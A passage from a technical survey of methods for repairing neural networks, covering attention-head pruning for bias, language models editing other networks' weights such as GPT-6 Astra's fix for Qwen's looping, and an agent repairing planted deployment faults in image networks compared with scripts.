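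Dasu and colleagues trained small networks to predict how biased a language model would be, and how well it would predict text, with a given set of attention heads switched off. They used these predictions instead of running the full model as they searched for good combinations by simulated annealing, which changes one head at a time and sometimes accepts a worse combination to avoid getting stuck. Gender bias fell by up to 40%. In four of the six models, the method found combinations that left the model both less biased and better at predicting text than the best earlier method did.

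That earlier method scored heads individually, as CARE does with neurons. Dasu and colleagues object that removing either of two heads may reduce bias even if removing both does not. Their measure of bias also allows levelling down, because it adds up how far the toxicity of the text about each group is from the average. If three groups score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the bias is 0.2. If all three score 0.3, the bias is zero, although the text about two of the groups has become more toxic.

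*A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) describes STAR, a repair tool for language models that write code. STAR uses activations and gradients to find the neurons most relevant to a failure, then calculates the change to each neuron with a formula instead of testing large numbers of random patches.

### Weight-space programming

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues showed in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that a general-purpose language model can edit another network's weights without gradient descent. They call this weight-space programming. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a small network that kept getting stuck while controlling a simulated car. The network had 172,000 weights, and its success rate rose from 0% to 100% after the edit, according to honnibal (2026) in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*.

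Takehi and colleagues' best-known experiment involved a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats the same lines until it runs out of tokens. They asked Astra to make Qwen better at maths, and Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Barry explains the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning, and ran them through Qwen. The difference between the average activations gave a direction, *u*, in which the activations move when the model loops. Astra then changed some columns *w* of the weight matrices in two layers:

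w ← w − α(u·w)u

Suppose *u* is (1, 0) and a column is (0.5, 0.2). With α = 1, the column becomes (0, 0.2) and no longer contributes to looping. With α = 6, it becomes (−2.5, 0.2) and pushes the model away from looping. Astra settled on α = 6 for the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to looping.

This changed about 131,000 weights, but once Astra had the direction, the only remaining choices were which layers and columns to edit and how large α should be. Arachne could not search for 131,000 independent values, so structured edits like this are one way to repair a large network with a small search.

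The edit can be produced without a language model. Barry replaced most of Astra's trial and error, which had taken about eight hours, with a linear program that takes about a minute to solve. In Barry's tests, the unedited model scored 7.0%, Astra's edit 50.9% and the linear program 51.7%. The linear program changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit. A version that also used a simple repetition detector to find the direction scored 47.8%. However, Barry designed the program after studying Astra's solution. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction.

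The edit also seems to have restored an ability Qwen already had. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with its long reasoning mode off, as it is by default. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the maths score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

### Planted faults in language models

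Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, asked Qwen3.5-27B to repair a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten eight rows of one weight matrix with noise 200 times as large as its normal spread, after which the copy solved none of 200 maths problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupt.

After several failed edits, the model compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with the typical weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model then capped the largest weights in that matrix and 19 others, which raised accuracy to 33%; the undamaged model scored 58.5%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55%, so the model found the fault but lost 22 points by changing the other 19 matrices. Smaller models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights all failed to repair damaged copies of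 themselves.

A simple rule can also find this kind of damage. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted similar noise in image networks. A script that sets unusually large rows to zero recovered 94–100% of the lost performance. They did not test the script on Fan and colleagues' model.

Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, compared a language model directly with scripts and search. They damaged two layers in each of five small language models by adding a component in one direction to 64 columns of a weight matrix. Every method could repair the damage with the same operation, which estimates the direction and subtracts it, as in the Qwen edit. The methods differed in how they chose the layers, columns, direction and strength. These are the average scores on 64 word-completion questions for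 the three models that generate text:

| | SmolLM2, 135M weights | Pythia, 70M weights | Qwen2.5, 500M weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.0% | 70.3% | 76.6% |
| Damaged | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed rule, one edit | 74.5% | 66.1% | 54.2% |
| Script, five preset edits | 74.5% | 66.1% | 75.5% |
| Language model with feedback | 74.5% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| Bayesian search, five tests | 74.5% | 0% | 76.6% |
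| Random search, five tests | 39.6% | 0% | 1.6% |

The script did about as well as the language model on all three. Feedback mattered on Qwen2.5, where the fixed rule worked on two of the three damaged versions but failed on the third. The Bayesian search, which uses earlier results to choose the next edit, matched the language model on two networks but failed completely on Pythia. It had only five tests, so this is weak evidence about a search as long as Arachne's. Another method chose the correct two layers in Pythia but scored zero, so finding the right layers was not enough.

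### Agents that repair deployment faults

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues studied faults that arise when someone moves a working image network to a new system. The network still runs with these faults, but its results get worse. For example, the new system might reverse the colour channels, or a conversion program might flip the kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides over an image. The software that reads the output might expect box coordinates in a different order.

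They planted such faults in two image classifiers, a segmentation network that labels every pixel, and a detector that draws boxes around objects. Each fault had a known exact or near-exact inverse. For example, a neuron in the first layer might compute 2x, but the new system sends it 1 − x instead of x. Changing the weight to −2 and adding 2 restores the original result, since 2 − 2(1 − x) = 2x.

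The agent was Claude Opus 5.5, a language model. It could read the weights, write code and run the network up to 50 times, on at most 200 images each time (500 for the classifiers), but it could not use gradients or see the original weights. Except in the first round, Li and colleagues did not tell it whether there was a fault. It had to submit a verdict, a diagnosis and an edit, which could be empty.

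A network counted as repaired if the edit recovered at least 80% of the lost performance on separate test images. For instance, if a fault lowered accuracy from 80% to 40%, the edit had to raise it to at least 72%.

| Round | Faulted networks repaired | Faults missed | Sound networks edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, agent told of a fault | 41 of 42 | 1 | none included |
| Classification, agent not told | 14 of 24 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
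| Vision transformer, with and without reference statistics | 12 of 24 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Segmentation, first round | 15 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, harder faults | 11 of 18 | 0 | none included |
| Object detection | 7 of 15 | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, unpublished weights | 8 of 9 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, new types of fault | 15 of 15 | 0 | none included |
| Total | 123 of 162 | 12 | 0 of 21 |

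The agent's success depended on its diagnosis. It repaired the network in 115 of 124 runs when it correctly named both the fault and its location, in 8 of 25 when the diagnosis was partly right, and in 0 of 13 when it was wrong. Li and colleagues' choice of faults partly explains this, because someone who can name a flipped kernel already knows how to undo it.

No edit noticeably lowered a network's score, whereas retraining all the weights on a few hundred labelled images lowered the sound classifiers' accuracy by 1.9 to 13 points. With only 21 sound networks, the results are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 13%.

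#### Could a script do the same?

After the main rounds, Li and colleagues wrote a script that tries a list of possible repairs and keeps those that improve the score on labelled images. Of the 48 faulted segmentation and detection networks, the script repaired 30 and the agent repaired 33. The script had an advantage because its designers knew the types of fault and had seen the agent's solutions.

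Li and colleagues then planted five new types of fault that the script did not cover, such as reversing the sign of a layer's weights. The agent repaired all 15 networks and the script repaired four. This test favoured the agent because they deliberately chose faults the script had no checks for, and adding five more checks would let the script repair them too. The agent's advantage is that nobody has to think of the fault in advance, but it takes between a few minutes and an hour per network, compared with seconds to minutes for the script.

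#### Where the agent failed

The agent found faults most reliably when the network contained a record of its normal behaviour. Many convolutional networks store the average and variance of their activations from training, so a fault shows up at the first layer where the current values don't match the stored ones. The vision transformer stores no such record. When Li and colleagues supplied one, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faulty transformers and missed none. Without it, the agent repaired 4 and missed 4. Three scripts given the same record repaired none of the 12.

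All 12 missed faults were in networks without a reliable record of their normal activations. The detector stores such a record, but the values do not match its normal activations, and the agent failed to repair any of the detector's three networks with flipped kernels.

The agent also had trouble with shuffled channels. It could often find the affected layer, but working out the original order of 256 channels is much harder than reversing a flip. When a network had two faults, the agent often stopped after repairing the larger one.

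Li and colleagues used only three networks per condition and one agent model. They enforced the rules by reviewing transcripts rather than with technical barriers. Leaving out six doubtful runs reduces the total to 120 repairs out of 158, which hardly changes the result.

### How deployment faults differ from learned mistakes

A deployment fault has a definite cause and a correct repair because an earlier version of the network worked. But if a trained network has always labelled a particular cat as a dog, there may be no earlier version that got it right, and so no agreed diagnosis. The agent's success in repairing 115 of the 124 faults it diagnosed correctly therefore has no direct counterpart in Arachne's usual task of correcting such errors.

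The agent often found faults by comparing current activations with those stored from training. If the network learned the mistake during training, the stored activations already reflect it, so the comparison may show nothing unusual.

The repairs also differ in size. Flipping the 3 × 3 kernels of a layer with 256 input and 256 output channels moves about 524,000 weights. Arachne changes about a dozen, so it could at best compensate for part of the damage. Li and colleagues did not test Arachne or CARE, so their results do not show whether either tool's localisation works.

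They do suggest what to check before using these tools. If a network got worse after someone moved or converted it, comparing it with the original will usually reveal the cause. If there is no original, a script can test for common faults, and an agent may find others.

Qwen's loops are closer to a learned mistake, since they came from training rather than a conversion error. Astra could correct them because looping moves the activations in a consistent direction, which a few pairs of texts were enough to identify. A similar edit might work for cats labelled as dogs if those errors also share a direction. It is less likely to work for a random mixture of errors, which is also harder to repair with Arachne.
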